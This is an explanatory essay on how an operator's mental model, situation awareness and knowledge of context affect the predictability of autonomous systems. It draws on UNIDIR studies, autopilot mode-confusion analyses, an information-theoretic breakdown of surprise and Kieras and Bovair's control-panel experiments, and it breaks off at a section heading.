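# How an operator's understanding of an autonomous system affects whether its actions can be predicted

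## What it means to predict an autonomous system, and what prediction depends on

An autonomous system is a machine that, once switched on, carries out a task by responding to its surroundings without further instruction. Aircraft autopilots, robot vacuum cleaners, partly automated cars and some air-defence guns fit that description to differing degrees. An operator is the person who activates, supervises or directs such a machine while it is in use, and much of an operator's work is anticipating what the machine will do. How well an operator can do that depends on the machine, where it is working, and how well that operator understands the machine.

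*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a drone that flies alone into a cave. Suppose its job is to map the cave, and it has mapped many others without trouble. The operator waiting outside can be fairly sure that it will come out with a usable map, but cannot say whether it will turn left or right after forty metres, because nobody outside knows whether there is a fork, a rockfall or a flooded passage there. The operator can predict the result of the mission but not the drone's individual moves, even if the drone is working properly and the operator fully understands it.

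### Three kinds of predictability

UNIDIR staff wrote in *Mystery Machines* (2020), the press release announcing the study, that there was still "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. Holland Michel addressed this by distinguishing three senses of the word.

Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or in earlier use. If the cave drone crashes on a fifth of its flights in both the test tunnels and real caves, it has high technical predictability, even though it performs poorly.

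Operational predictability is how well someone can anticipate the system's individual actions on a given mission, such as turning, pausing, or aborting the mission to fly back. Predictability of effects is how well someone can anticipate the results of using the system, even if they cannot anticipate the actions that produce them.

The cave drone has high technical predictability and predictable effects, but low operational predictability. A system can also have predictable actions and unpredictable effects. A garden sprinkler on a timer comes on at six every morning, but whether it waters the lawn or floods it depends on how much it rained overnight.

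Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022), define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" They apply it to correct and incorrect outcomes alike, so a system can be right and still be unpredictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), separates a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome. The broad sense includes both actions and effects, which Holland Michel treats separately. His division is worth keeping because an operator can predict one without the other.

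The kind of prediction an operator needs depends on the job. Someone deciding whether to launch the drone needs to foresee its effects, while someone standing by with a stop button needs to foresee individual actions early enough to press it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the related point that full predictability is not always necessary or practical, and that people sometimes want a system because its output will be original. For example, a drone that maps an unexplored cave is useful because its operator doesn't already know the cave's layout.

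### Why a reliable system can still fail unpredictably

The ICRC distinguishes a system's predictability, a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance, from its reliability, a measure of how often it fails.

Two imaginary drones show the difference between reliability and predictability. One fails on five flights in a hundred, always in thick dust. The other fails on one flight in a thousand, and its failures have no known feature in common. The first drone fails fifty times as often, but an operator who knows about the dust can foresee every failure and ground the drone that day. The second drone's operator can forecast roughly how many flights will fail, but not which ones.

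High reliability also gives the operator few failures to learn from. If each flight independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, an operator who has flown two hundred times has about an 82 per cent chance of never having seen one. An operator with this experience grows more confident without learning anything about where the system fails.

Scattered failures are a particular problem in systems that learn from data. Mechanical systems typically fail in repeatable ways, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), whereas AI failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate. A system may do extremely well on data like its training set but falter in a new environment. The operator's sense of what is difficult is little help in predicting these failures. As the ICRC points out, image-recognition software has no grasp of meaning or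 context, so it makes mistakes that a human never would. It may misidentify what is in a clear, well-lit scene that looks easy to a person.

More testing reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because tests measure performance only in the conditions that the testers thought of. UNIDIR (2021), announcing a later report called *Known Unknowns*, explained that an autonomous system needs incoming data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop it, and that conflict makes all of these harder to achieve. The report's summary in UNIDIR (2023), a catalogue of the institute's publications, describes the resulting failures as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. That wording is a little strong if it means that nobody can anticipate anything about them. An operator who knows that failures will happen, but not when or how, can still make a coarse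 prediction, which is enough to justify keeping people out of the way but does not help in deciding when to intervene.

*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that more autonomy and machine learning can make a system more accurate at some tasks but its performance less predictable. If the system keeps learning after its release, earlier tests no longer fully describe how it behaves.

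### The setting

According to Holland Michel, operational predictability depends on consistency, the context in which the system works, and the operator's capacity to understand the system.

Even a simple autonomous system can be unpredictable when its operator does not know what it will encounter. The ICRC describes loitering weapons, a cross between a missile and a drone, that have autonomous modes for attacking radars with a pre-programmed radio signature. An operator could memorize this rule and still not know which radar will be transmitting when the weapon comes within range, so they cannot predict the exact target, time or place of the attack. Most existing weapons with autonomous targeting run on fairly simple rule-based software like this, so their unpredictability does not come from machine learning.

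An operator who understands an autonomous system can predict what it will do under given conditions. For example, the operator of a drone in a cave may know that it will take the wider branch if it meets a fork. Which conditions the drone meets depends on the cave, so an operator who understands the drone perfectly but knows nothing about the cave cannot predict what the drone will actually do.

Prediction depends partly on context. A cluttered or changing environment produces more situations that the operator has not thought about, and the task determines how much effect a wrong output can have before a person sees it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of object-identification software whose workings its users cannot inspect. If a weapon engaged whatever the software labeled a threat, the result could be mistaken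 engagements that nobody foresaw or perhaps could have foreseen. If the software only displayed labels on a screen, a person would have a chance to catch the error first.

Small uncertainties compound over a long deployment. Suppose an operator has a 90 per cent chance of correctly predicting the drone's move at each junction, independent of the other junctions. The chance of predicting every move correctly is about 35 per cent over ten junctions and about 4 per cent over thirty, even though the operator's understanding of the drone has not worsened.

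Interactions between machines produce behaviour that no single machine shows alone. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, warn that hidden interactions between systems, such as those in a swarm, can create feedback loops. Someone who understands one drone thoroughly may still be unable to predict what twelve will do together. Adversaries make prediction harder still, because they deliberately search for unusual cases. If the drone always takes the wider branch, its operator can predict its route, but so can anyone who wants to lay a trap there.

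The ICRC notes that limits on task, environment, time and area can make the consequences of using an autonomous system more predictable. Weapons already in service work under such limits. Most of them defend ships, bases or vehicles, attack objects rather than people, run in autonomous mode for short periods, and stay in one place. These limits reduce the number of situations the operator has to anticipate, without requiring the operator to understand the machine any better.

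### What the operator brings

Holland Michel uses "capacity for understanding" to mean how much of a system a given person can grasp at a given moment. It depends partly on technical expertise, but also on workload, experience with the particular machine, trust, and the interface that shows the operator the system's state. An operator watching four drones, for example, has a quarter of the attention to give to each.

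Trust affects how much an operator learns about a system. Operators who trust a machine too much stop watching it and don't learn how it behaves, while those who trust it too little keep overriding it and don't see what it would have done. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* traces both errors, in past military automation, to how designers presented the system and what feedback it gave. A good interface doesn't help an operator who can't interpret what it shows. According to the UNIDIR catalogue's summary of a 2022 report on human–machine interfaces, making the best use of them depends on training, ergonomics and the context of use, as well as on the special difficulties of systems that learn.

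An operator's understanding of a system depends on a mental model, an internal picture the operator uses to explain the system and predict what it will do. Two psychologists gave the idea its modern form in the early 1980s. Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people often reason by building a small model of a situation in their heads and drawing the answer from it, rather than by applying rules of logic. Donald Norman studied the models people form of actual devices and found them incomplete, unstable and partly superstitious. People using pocket calculators, for instance, would press the "clear" key several times when once was enough. Norman also found that people had only a limited ability to "run" their models to make predictions.

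A mental model can include structural knowledge, which is how a system works inside, and functional knowledge, which is what it does in which conditions, including where it fails. For a household thermostat, structural knowledge might be that it is a switch, as it is in many homes, which runs the heater at full output until the room reaches the set temperature and then turns it off. Functional knowledge might be that the house takes forty minutes to warm up, that the back bedroom never gets warm, and that the heating cuts out early when the sun falls on the thermostat. A person can know all of this without knowing how the thermostat works inside.

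Each kind of knowledge yields predictions that the other may miss. In the 1980s the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed American householders about their heating and found that some thought of the thermostat as a valve, like a gas tap, which released heat faster at a higher setting. On a cold morning they would turn it well up to warm the house quickly. With a simple on–off heater, this doesn't warm the house any faster, and the room ends up too hot. A little structural knowledge corrects the mistake. But Kempton also pointed out that the valve theory gives correct answers to some everyday questions, such as whether a higher setting burns more fuel. People who are wrong about how a device works can still predict its behavior well enough in the situations they usually meet.

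Structural knowledge should be more useful than functional knowledge in cases the person has never met. Someone who knows that the thermostat is a temperature switch can work out that a lamp placed beside it will turn the heating off. But the person has to actually work this out, and the mechanism has to be simple enough for anyone to do so. Many machine-learning systems are too complex for this. The ICRC judges it difficult, and in many cases impossible, for a user to know how such a system reaches its output. Operators of these systems have to rely mostly on functional knowledge. The most valuable part of that knowledge is where the system fails, which is also the hardest part to learn when failures are rare.

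### From knowing the system to knowing what it will do next

An operator's mental model of a system lasts from one situation to the next, but predicting the system's next action also requires knowledge of the current situation. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) call this knowledge situation awareness. The standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next.

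In the cave, perception might be noticing on the display that the drone has hovered in place for twenty seconds. Understanding is realising that dust is blocking its laser scanner. Projection is expecting the drone to back up to the last junction and, if the dust spreads there, fly home when the battery falls to a third. Projection is close to what Holland Michel means by anticipating individual actions, and it depends on both perception and understanding. An operator who doesn't know the drone's battery rule can read the display, diagnose the dust correctly, and still not expect the drone to fly home. Researchers call it an automation surprise when a machine does something its operator did not expect, and the best-known cases come from airline cockpits.

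An operator who understands the system also needs current information about its situation to predict its actions reliably. Once the drone is deep enough in the cave for rock to block its radio link, even an expert operator must rely on a general understanding of the drone and a guess about the cave. The ICRC lists situational awareness among its requirements for supervising an autonomous system, along with enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. An operator may have that awareness when the drone enters the cave and lose it a minute later.

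This is why the same system can be predictable to one person and not to another. For example, a drone's programmer knows the route-planning code and can say what the drone will do at any fork described exactly, but has never flown it underground. A veteran operator can't read the code but knows from two years of flights that the drone stalls over still water. A recruit who finished the course last week has read about both the route planning and the stalls, but is now minding four drones at once. If there is a pool around the next bend, the veteran is likely to foresee the stall. The programmer may not, if the cause lies in how the scanner handles reflections rather than in the code. The recruit has learned about the stall but may not recall it in time.

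Spazian and colleagues deny that predictability and understandability are "static or universally measurable qualities". They argue that an operator's ability to anticipate a system depends on that person's capacity for understanding and on the environment. Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, by contrast lists understanding the weapon, understanding the environment, and predictability and reliability as separate elements of human control. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, holds that a user without a sufficient understanding of the system loses predictability.

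Listing factors separately works for technical predictability, which a laboratory can measure by comparing one set of results with another, regardless of who is watching. Operational predictability requires considering the factors together, because a finding that "the drone is predictable" is incomplete without specifying to whom, in what sort of cave, and with how many other drones to watch.

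## Formal theory: how much an operator must know to predict a system

An operator can predict a machine without knowing everything about it. Around 2000, a few computer scientists and psychologists, most of them working on airliner autopilots, tried to define exactly how much knowledge is enough. Autopilots suited the question because they have many modes. A mode is a state of an automated system that determines what effect an input or event has, so turning a dial may change the rate of climb in one mode and cancel an earlier instruction in another. A pilot who is mistaken about the mode will mispredict the effect of turning the dial, however well they know the cockpit.

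### A test for whether a mental model is good enough

Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion set out such a test in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). They describe the machine as a state machine, a list of its possible states and the events that move it from one to another. The operator causes some of these events, such as a button press, while others, such as a battery running low, happen without the operator. They also describe the operator's mental model in this way, and specify which states the operator must tell apart to do the job.

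The analyst starts the machine's description and the operator's model in matching states, feeds both the same events and compares them after each one. The operator's model fails if it ever gives the wrong mode for the machine, or if the machine makes a change that matters to the job and the model doesn't include it. The model is adequate if neither can happen in any sequence of events. Differences that don't matter to the job don't count, so an adequate model can be far smaller than the machine's description.

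Take the cave drone again, with some invented details. Suppose it has forty internal states in which it hovers, depending on which sensor checks it is running, and a "resume" button that ends the hover. If resume always sends the drone deeper into the cave, the operator can treat all forty as a single "hovering" state and always predict correctly. But if resume sends the drone home when the battery is below a third, the operator needs two hovering states and a battery gauge to tell them apart. Without the gauge, even the engineer who wrote the code and knows all forty states won't know which way the drone will go.

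The operator therefore passes the test with two states and a gauge but fails it with forty states and no gauge. Functional knowledge alone is also enough to pass, so the operator must know what the drone does at each battery level, but not why the rule exists or how the drone measures its charge. Structural knowledge might still help someone learn or remember the rule, but the test doesn't address human learning or memory.

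Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, propose a formal procedure for generating the interface and the user manual. The procedure covers what information the operator gets, but not how the screen looks.

### A climb that does not stop

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies the method from start to finish to a small case. The case comes from a NASA study in which twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

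Air traffic control cleared one crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the chosen height. He set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute. At 4,000 feet he pressed a button that made the autopilot climb at a constant airspeed instead. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet to begin levelling off, so the autopilot automatically switched to a separate mode for doing this, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to set a climb rate of about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot back into a plain climb, and with the capture disarmed, it would no longer stop at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed that height the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude-hold button, and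 the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The capture had in fact armed. The remark suggests that the captain knew of only one way the capture could be off, which was if it had never been on.

Rushby imagines a pilot who believes that the climb mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and that the capture setting controls whether the climb has a limit. The pilot also believes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. Rushby writes the autopilot and the pilot's beliefs as two sets of rules, leaving out speeds and climb rates because only mode changes matter here.

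| Event | What the autopilot does | What the pilot believes happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if it is already armed | The same |
| Pilot selects a climb mode (constant vertical speed or constant airspeed) | Climbs in that mode and leaves the capture setting alone | The same |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | Holds the present altitude and leaves the capture setting alone | The same |
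| Aircraft comes near the chosen altitude | If capture is armed, enters the levelling-off mode and disarms capture | Nothing |
| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If levelling off, or if capture is armed, holds that altitude with capture off | If capture is on, holds that altitude and turns capture off |

The autopilot and the pilot's model differ when the aircraft nears the chosen altitude, but the model is inadequate only if it ever gives the pilot a false expectation about levelling off. A pilot could know about the levelling-off mode and reasonably regard it as the way capture works. The autopilot will level off if capture is armed or if it has already begun the manoeuvre.

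| Step | Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| 1 | Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

At step 2 the pilot has missed a change inside the autopilot but still predicts the right outcome. The pilot's prediction first fails at step 3. The same turn of the wheel would have been harmless a few seconds earlier, and the pilot could tell the two situations apart only by a change that the mental model leaves out.

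Rushby gave both sets of rules to Murφ, a program from Stanford University, which found this sequence of events in 0.24 seconds. Murφ applies the rules in every possible order until it finds a disagreement or runs out of states, an exhaustive search called model checking. A test pilot in a simulator behaves more like a real pilot than a table of beliefs does, but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. The rest matter because, as Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu write in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, failures in such systems can come from unexpected interactions between the parts. Rushby says he does not know whether his rules match the real MD-88 autopilot, so the exercise demonstrates the method rather than auditing the aircraft.

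### Three ways to repair it

Training could add the missing rule to the pilot's model: near the chosen altitude the autopilot begins to level off, and from then on selecting a climb mode cancels the limit. The pilot would still have to know when leveling off has begun. That point varies from flight to flight with the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height), and the crew cannot set it, according to Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. When they asked pilots to explain a similar surprise, about half gave only correct explanations. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots, for each mode, what the autopilot is controlling, which data it uses, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches or misses them. Nearly all of that is functional knowledge, and the last item is the one Rushby's pilot lacks.

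Operators therefore need a better display as well as training. On the MD-88, the only sign that the aircraft had become vulnerable was that a small window changed from "ALT" to blank. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second later, too soon for anyone to have noticed the change, but he then had about a dozen seconds before passing 5,000 feet. A warning that appeared, such as "no altitude limit", would have been easier to notice than a label that disappeared.

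The safety researchers Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had suggested changing the autopilot so that capture stays armed until the aircraft is actually holding the chosen altitude. A new climb command during the levelling-off would then change how the aircraft climbs but leave the limit in place, as the pilot expects. When Rushby made this change in his rules, the program found that a pilot who selected altitude hold on the way up would now unknowingly disarm the capture. He changed the rules again so that altitude hold only suspends the capture. The program then found that a pilot who pressed the capture button during the levelling-off would think the capture was off while the aircraft continued to level off. The original design had another form of this problem. After Rushby made the button do nothing in that mode, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no more disagreements.

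That clean result rests on a slightly generous assumption about the pilot. Rushby's last rule makes the pilot's model ignore the button press, as the machine does, so the pilot must know that the button has no effect at that moment. Still, even with an autopilot that has only four modes and one switch, experienced people working by hand fixed one surprise and introduced another.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that flips the pilot's belief about the capture at arbitrary moments. Disagreements came back at once. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot look at it before every action instead of relying on memory. The pilot's belief was then correct after every action the pilot took.

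### What routine use removes from a mental model

A mental model can also start out adequate and get worse. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) describes how this happens. With help from the training department of the Belgian airline Sabena, he wrote out the forty-four rules by which four modes of a Boeing 737 autopilot arm, engage and disengage. He could not get them all from the operations manual, which was incomplete in places and wrong in others. He estimated that the pilot of such an aircraft would have to remember well over a hundred rules in all.

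Javaux proposes that pilots forget rules that rarely apply, as well as parts of rules they use all the time. If one of a rule's conditions is nearly always true when the pilot applies the rule, that condition makes no difference to what the pilot sees, and the pilot forgets it. Javaux calls this frequential simplification.

For example, a pilot can make the 737 hold its present altitude by pressing a switch, unless the autopilot is already following the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. Pilots use the switch several times a flight but hardly ever while on the beam, so they remember only that pressing it holds the altitude. When a controller asks them to level off late in an approach, they press the switch repeatedly and nothing happens.

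A second process, inferential simplification, merges similar rules. Several of the 737's climbing modes end with the autopilot levelling off at the chosen altitude. The mode for abandoning a landing usually ends the same way, but only if the chosen altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began and the tailplane trim is suitable. Both conditions are nearly always true, so frequential simplification removes them from the pilot's understanding, and the pilot comes to assume that this mode levels off like the others. A pilot who assumes this may not check that the aircraft has levelled off.

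Rushby's case would fit this account too. Pilots probably make most changes to their climb settings well before the autopilot starts to level off, so even a pilot who had learned the exception would rarely see it confirmed. A reliable machine can thus lead its operator to gradually forget warnings they have already learned.

The evidence for all this was thin when Javaux published it, and he calls the results preliminary. He estimated the frequencies from interviews with instructors, and instructors at the same airline confirmed many of the errors. In several cases, though, he predicted a difficulty that nobody had yet reported to him and the instructors then recognised it, which is better support than explaining errors already reported.

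Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, combined the two lines of work by checking a simplified mental model against the Airbus A320's speed protection. If an A320 descending at a set rate went too fast, the autopilot switched to a mode that gave priority to speed and headed for the altitude the pilots had dialled in. That altitude was normally below the aircraft, so the aircraft kept descending, but less steeply. Late in an approach, however, pilots dial in the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. If they then extended the flaps too early, which lowers the maximum permitted speed, the protection took effect and the aircraft began to climb. This happened several times in airline service, and Airbus offered a redesign that stays in the original mode and reduces the rate of descent.

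Crow and her colleagues gave their imagined pilot a model without this rare change of mode, and the program found the mismatch between that model and the aircraft. They acknowledge that they knew where to look, so the result shows that the method can represent such a fault, but it is less clear whether the method would have caught this one before the aircraft flew.

The same paper estimates how much a pilot can safely forget. Javaux had seven Airbus instructors and test pilots rate the importance of every condition for the 268 possible mode changes of the Airbus A340 autopilot, on a scale from 1 to 4. Dropping the conditions that scored below 2.5 leaves what the paper calls a minimal safe mental model. For instance, to engage both autopilots at once, the pilot would need to remember the conditions on approach mode and airspeed but could forget the limits on pitch and bank. The experts agreed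 about some mode changes and differed widely about others. They based their ratings on incidents and awkward situations they recalled, and Crow and colleagues note that this approach had missed the A320 climb. Experts will tend to give a low score to a condition they have half forgotten themselves.

Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, proposes that designers account for forgetting when they test a design. They would write a mental model from the draft manual and check it against the machine, then simplify the model as Javaux describes and check it again, changing the design until even the simplified model passes. He proposes this because he thinks most automation surprises in the literature come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately. If he is right, more training would have done little for the pilots involved.

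I would put less weight on that claim than on the method.

The claim depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". An accurate model of the MD-88 capture is easy to write down (it is the middle column of the first table above), and the display did show the change, though faintly. But few people would keep that model in mind through hundreds of uneventful climbs.

### Adding chance and the surroundings

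The adequacy test gives only a yes or no answer, and in the cases above the machine always does the same thing in the same state. Many systems behave less regularly, and operators often have to predict them without seeing the whole situation. Information theory can put rough counterparts of Holland Michel's three factors (consistency, context and capacity for understanding) on a single scale.

The scale measures surprise in bits. If an operator gives an event a probability of q and it happens, the surprise is the base-2 logarithm of 1/q. An event forecast at 50 per cent brings 1 bit of surprise. One forecast at 98 per cent brings only 0.03 bits if it happens, but 5.64 bits if it doesn't.

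Let A be the system's action, O what the operator sees, and S the full state of the system and its surroundings, which fixes O. Let p be the true odds of each action given O, and q the operator's forecast. Then:

expected surprise = H(A|S) + I(A;S|O) + average KL(p‖q)

H(A|S) measures randomness, the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the full state. I(A;S|O) measures unseen context, which is how much learning the full state would reduce the uncertainty of someone who saw only what the operator sees but knew the true odds. The KL(p‖q) term measures the effect of mistaken understanding. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise from forecasting q when the odds are really p, and the formula averages it over everything the operator might see.

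The average surprise of any forecast equals H(A|O), the uncertainty about A that remains given O, plus the divergence. Because S determines O, H(A|O) equals H(A|S) + I(A;S|O). Substituting this sum for H(A|O) gives the formula.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vehicle stops for an obstacle 98 per cent of the time in clear light and 50 per cent in glare, and that the two conditions are equally common. The operator cannot tell them apart and expects the vehicle to stop 98 per cent of the time, but overall it stops only 74 per cent of the time.

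| Source of surprise | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Average of 0.14 (clear light) and 1.00 (glare) | 0.57 |
| Unseen context | Uncertainty at 74 per cent, 0.83, minus 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Mistaken understanding | Total surprise, 1.49, minus 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Total | 0.74 × 0.03 + 0.26 × 5.64 | 1.49 |

Better understanding can remove only the 0.66 bits. An operator who learns the true figure of 74 per cent gets down to 0.83 bits, and further study doesn't help as long as the operator can't tell glare from clear light. A glare indicator would bring that operator down to 0.57 bits. To go lower, engineers would have to make the vehicle more consistent.

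However, the indicator doesn't help an operator who doesn't know how glare affects the vehicle. If that operator still expects a stop 98 per cent of the time, the total stays at 1.49 bits. The 0.26 bits previously due to unseen context are now due to mistaken understanding, because the operator sees the glare but draws no conclusion from it.

Greater consistency can also make the vehicle harder to predict. Suppose it never stopped in glare. Its randomness would fall from 0.57 to 0.07 bits, but surprise would rise from 0.83 to 1.00 bits for an operator who knew the overall odds and couldn't detect glare, because the vehicle would now stop about half the time for no reason the operator could see. If the same operator had a glare indicator and knew how glare affects stopping, surprise would be only 0.07 bits. The vehicle would then be much easier to predict but more dangerous, like the drone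 that fails only in thick dust.

Degani and Heymann's test corresponds to a total of zero for the modes that matter. The drone without a battery gauge fails because its operator can't see part of the context, while Rushby's pilot fails because the pilot misunderstands the system, at least if there is time to read the display. Leaving an event out of a mental model amounts to giving it a probability of zero, so the surprise is infinite if the event happens.

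### Differences from the UNIDIR definitions

A system can be random in this formula's sense and still be technically predictable. The drone that consistently crashes on a fifth of its flights rates highly on Holland Michel's measure, but there are still about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether it will crash on the next flight.

His "context" also differs from the unseen context in the formula. It includes a cluttered cave, which adds nothing to the formula if the operator can see the clutter and knows how the drone responds to it. It leaves out a low battery, which is inside the machine but counts as unseen context if the operator can't see it.

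Capacity for understanding, as he defines it, includes the interface and the operator's workload. The formula separates these from the accuracy of the forecast, since a better interface changes what the operator sees. In practice they are not fully separate. An operator who knows that glare matters can check where the sun is, so better understanding can lead to better information. Better understanding removes only the last term if what the operator sees stays the same.

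Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or unseen context depends on how finely the analyst describes the state. If the vehicle's behaviour in glare depends on the angle of the sun, adding the angle to S moves some of the 0.57 bits from randomness to unseen context. For software that follows fixed rules, a complete enough description would leave no randomness.

The formula also weights surprises by how often they happen, not by how much harm they do. Suppose an autopilot levels off on 99.9 per cent of climbs and a pilot expects 99.99 per cent. The pilot's mistake adds only about 0.002 bits to the average, but on the one climb in a thousand when the autopilot fails to level off, the aircraft might fly into the path of another. This is why the forgetting that Javaux describes can have almost no effect on everyday prediction and still be dangerous.

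### What the theory leaves out

Rushby acknowledges that his method does not cover an operator's difficulty in recalling the right mental model, or excessive demands on attention. A pilot with an adequate mental model and a display that shows everything necessary can still look at the wrong instrument. The method also does not represent time, so the sequence in the table would be the same if the captain had ten seconds to see the label disappear instead of a tenth of a second.

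Writing a person's thinking as a short table is an approximation. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, study the reverse problem of giving a machine a finite-state model of its human partner. They learn the model from a computer simulation of human thought, and conclude that it cannot be exact because no finite list of states captures everything the simulation can do. Using recordings of real people would not solve the problem, since they may lack rare actions that are critical to safety.

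Systems that learn from data raise the same difficulty on the machine's side. An autopilot's designers choose its modes and can list them, but an image recogniser responds to the values of thousands or millions of pixels, and nobody can list all the combinations it will get wrong. The formula still applies, because an observer can estimate how often the system's actions match an operator's forecasts. But there is no short list of states to use in the adequacy test, so the operator has to rely on a rough idea of where the system's errors begin.

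## Laboratory experiments on teaching people how a device works

Degani and Heymann's test takes an operator's knowledge as given, but people have to learn what a machine does, remember it, and handle situations they weren't trained for. Structural knowledge might help them do this, or it might waste their time if they only need to learn the steps.

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) used a device that nobody had seen before to test whether knowing how a device works helps people learn to operate it. They saw strong intuitions on both sides. Almost anyone could dial an overseas call without knowing how a telephone exchange works, and some makers of word processors left such explanations out of their manuals, apparently as a matter of policy. But many of the mistakes people made with word processors seemed to come from not knowing how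 they worked.

### The control panel

The device was a panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four lights. The task was to make the last light flash. Normally, a person could do this by turning on the power, setting the selector to either of its two working positions, and pressing the matching button. Everyone learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults. Some faults required trying the other selector position, while others required reporting a breakdown and switching off.

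Half of the forty participants learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned that the panel fired the "phasers", or ray guns, of the starship in *Star Trek*, and studied a diagram of how it did so. Power flows from the ship into a booster, then into a main and a secondary accumulator, which store it. The selector connects one accumulator to the phasers, and the matching button releases the energy. The booster and the main accumulator each have a light that comes on only if the component is working and receiving power. The secondary accumulator has no light.

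Someone who knows the diagram can work out much of what the panel will do. If the power is on but the booster's light is off, nothing after the booster is getting energy, so no setting will fire the phasers. If the booster's light is on and the main accumulator's is off, the main accumulator has failed but the secondary one may still work. The rote group saw the same lights but had to memorise what to do for each pattern.

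| Measure | Learned the diagram first | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn one procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 79% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The shortcuts were possible because some of the procedures contained pointless steps, such as pressing the firing button when the booster was plainly dead.

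The diagram's effect varied widely between procedures. After a week, both groups were nearly perfect at firing from a working main accumulator (99 and 95 per cent correct). The diagram helped most when the secondary accumulator had failed and the person had to switch to the main one. The diagram group learned that procedure in 137 seconds, compared with 380 for the rote group, and a week later made no mistakes on it, while the rote group got it right 63 per cent of the time.

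People spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the diagram, which saved them about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so their training took about six minutes longer than the rote group's. The extra time is not worthwhile for anyone who will only use the panel when it is working.

The diagram group sometimes did worse than the rote group. They were about three times as likely to give up without pressing the firing button when they should have tried it. They also did badly when the phasers themselves had failed. In that case the main accumulator's light is on but nothing fires, so the fault must lie beyond the accumulators and trying the other one is pointless. Most of the diagram group tried it anyway. After a week they got this fault right 11 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the rote group. They could have worked out the answer from the diagram, but Kieras and Bovair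 think they had merged the fault procedures into a simple habit of always trying the other accumulator. Javaux's pilots took years rather than an afternoon, but they simplified their understanding of their autopilots in much the same way.

### Finding the steps without a teacher

If the diagram helps because people can reason from it, it should help most when nobody has taught them the steps. In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair gave ten new volunteers the panel without any procedures and asked them to think aloud. Five had learned the diagram.

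Those five found their first working procedure in an average of 7.4 actions, where the minimum was seven. Four of the other five happened on the secondary accumulator first, and needed an average of 26 actions, where the minimum was five. When the researchers then introduced the faults, the diagram group averaged 9.2 actions per fault on the first run and the others averaged 23.1. By their third run, the others averaged 8.2, about the same as the diagram group's 8.4 on its second.

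Practice had made up for not knowing how the panel worked, which was possible because every fault came up once in each run of sixteen trials. The operator of a drone that rarely fails gets no such practice and would have to reason out what had gone wrong.

The device followed fixed rules throughout, but one person without the diagram said, "It seems totally random." Others in that group suspected the experimenters of changing the rules, or guessed that the device would work every second time. In terms of the formula in the previous section, the apparent randomness came largely from their mistaken understanding.

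Even the diagram group could not foresee a failure of the secondary accumulator, because the panel looked normal until someone pressed the button and nothing happened. They were better prepared to respond afterwards, because they knew what a failed press could mean and what to try next.

### Which part of the explanation mattered

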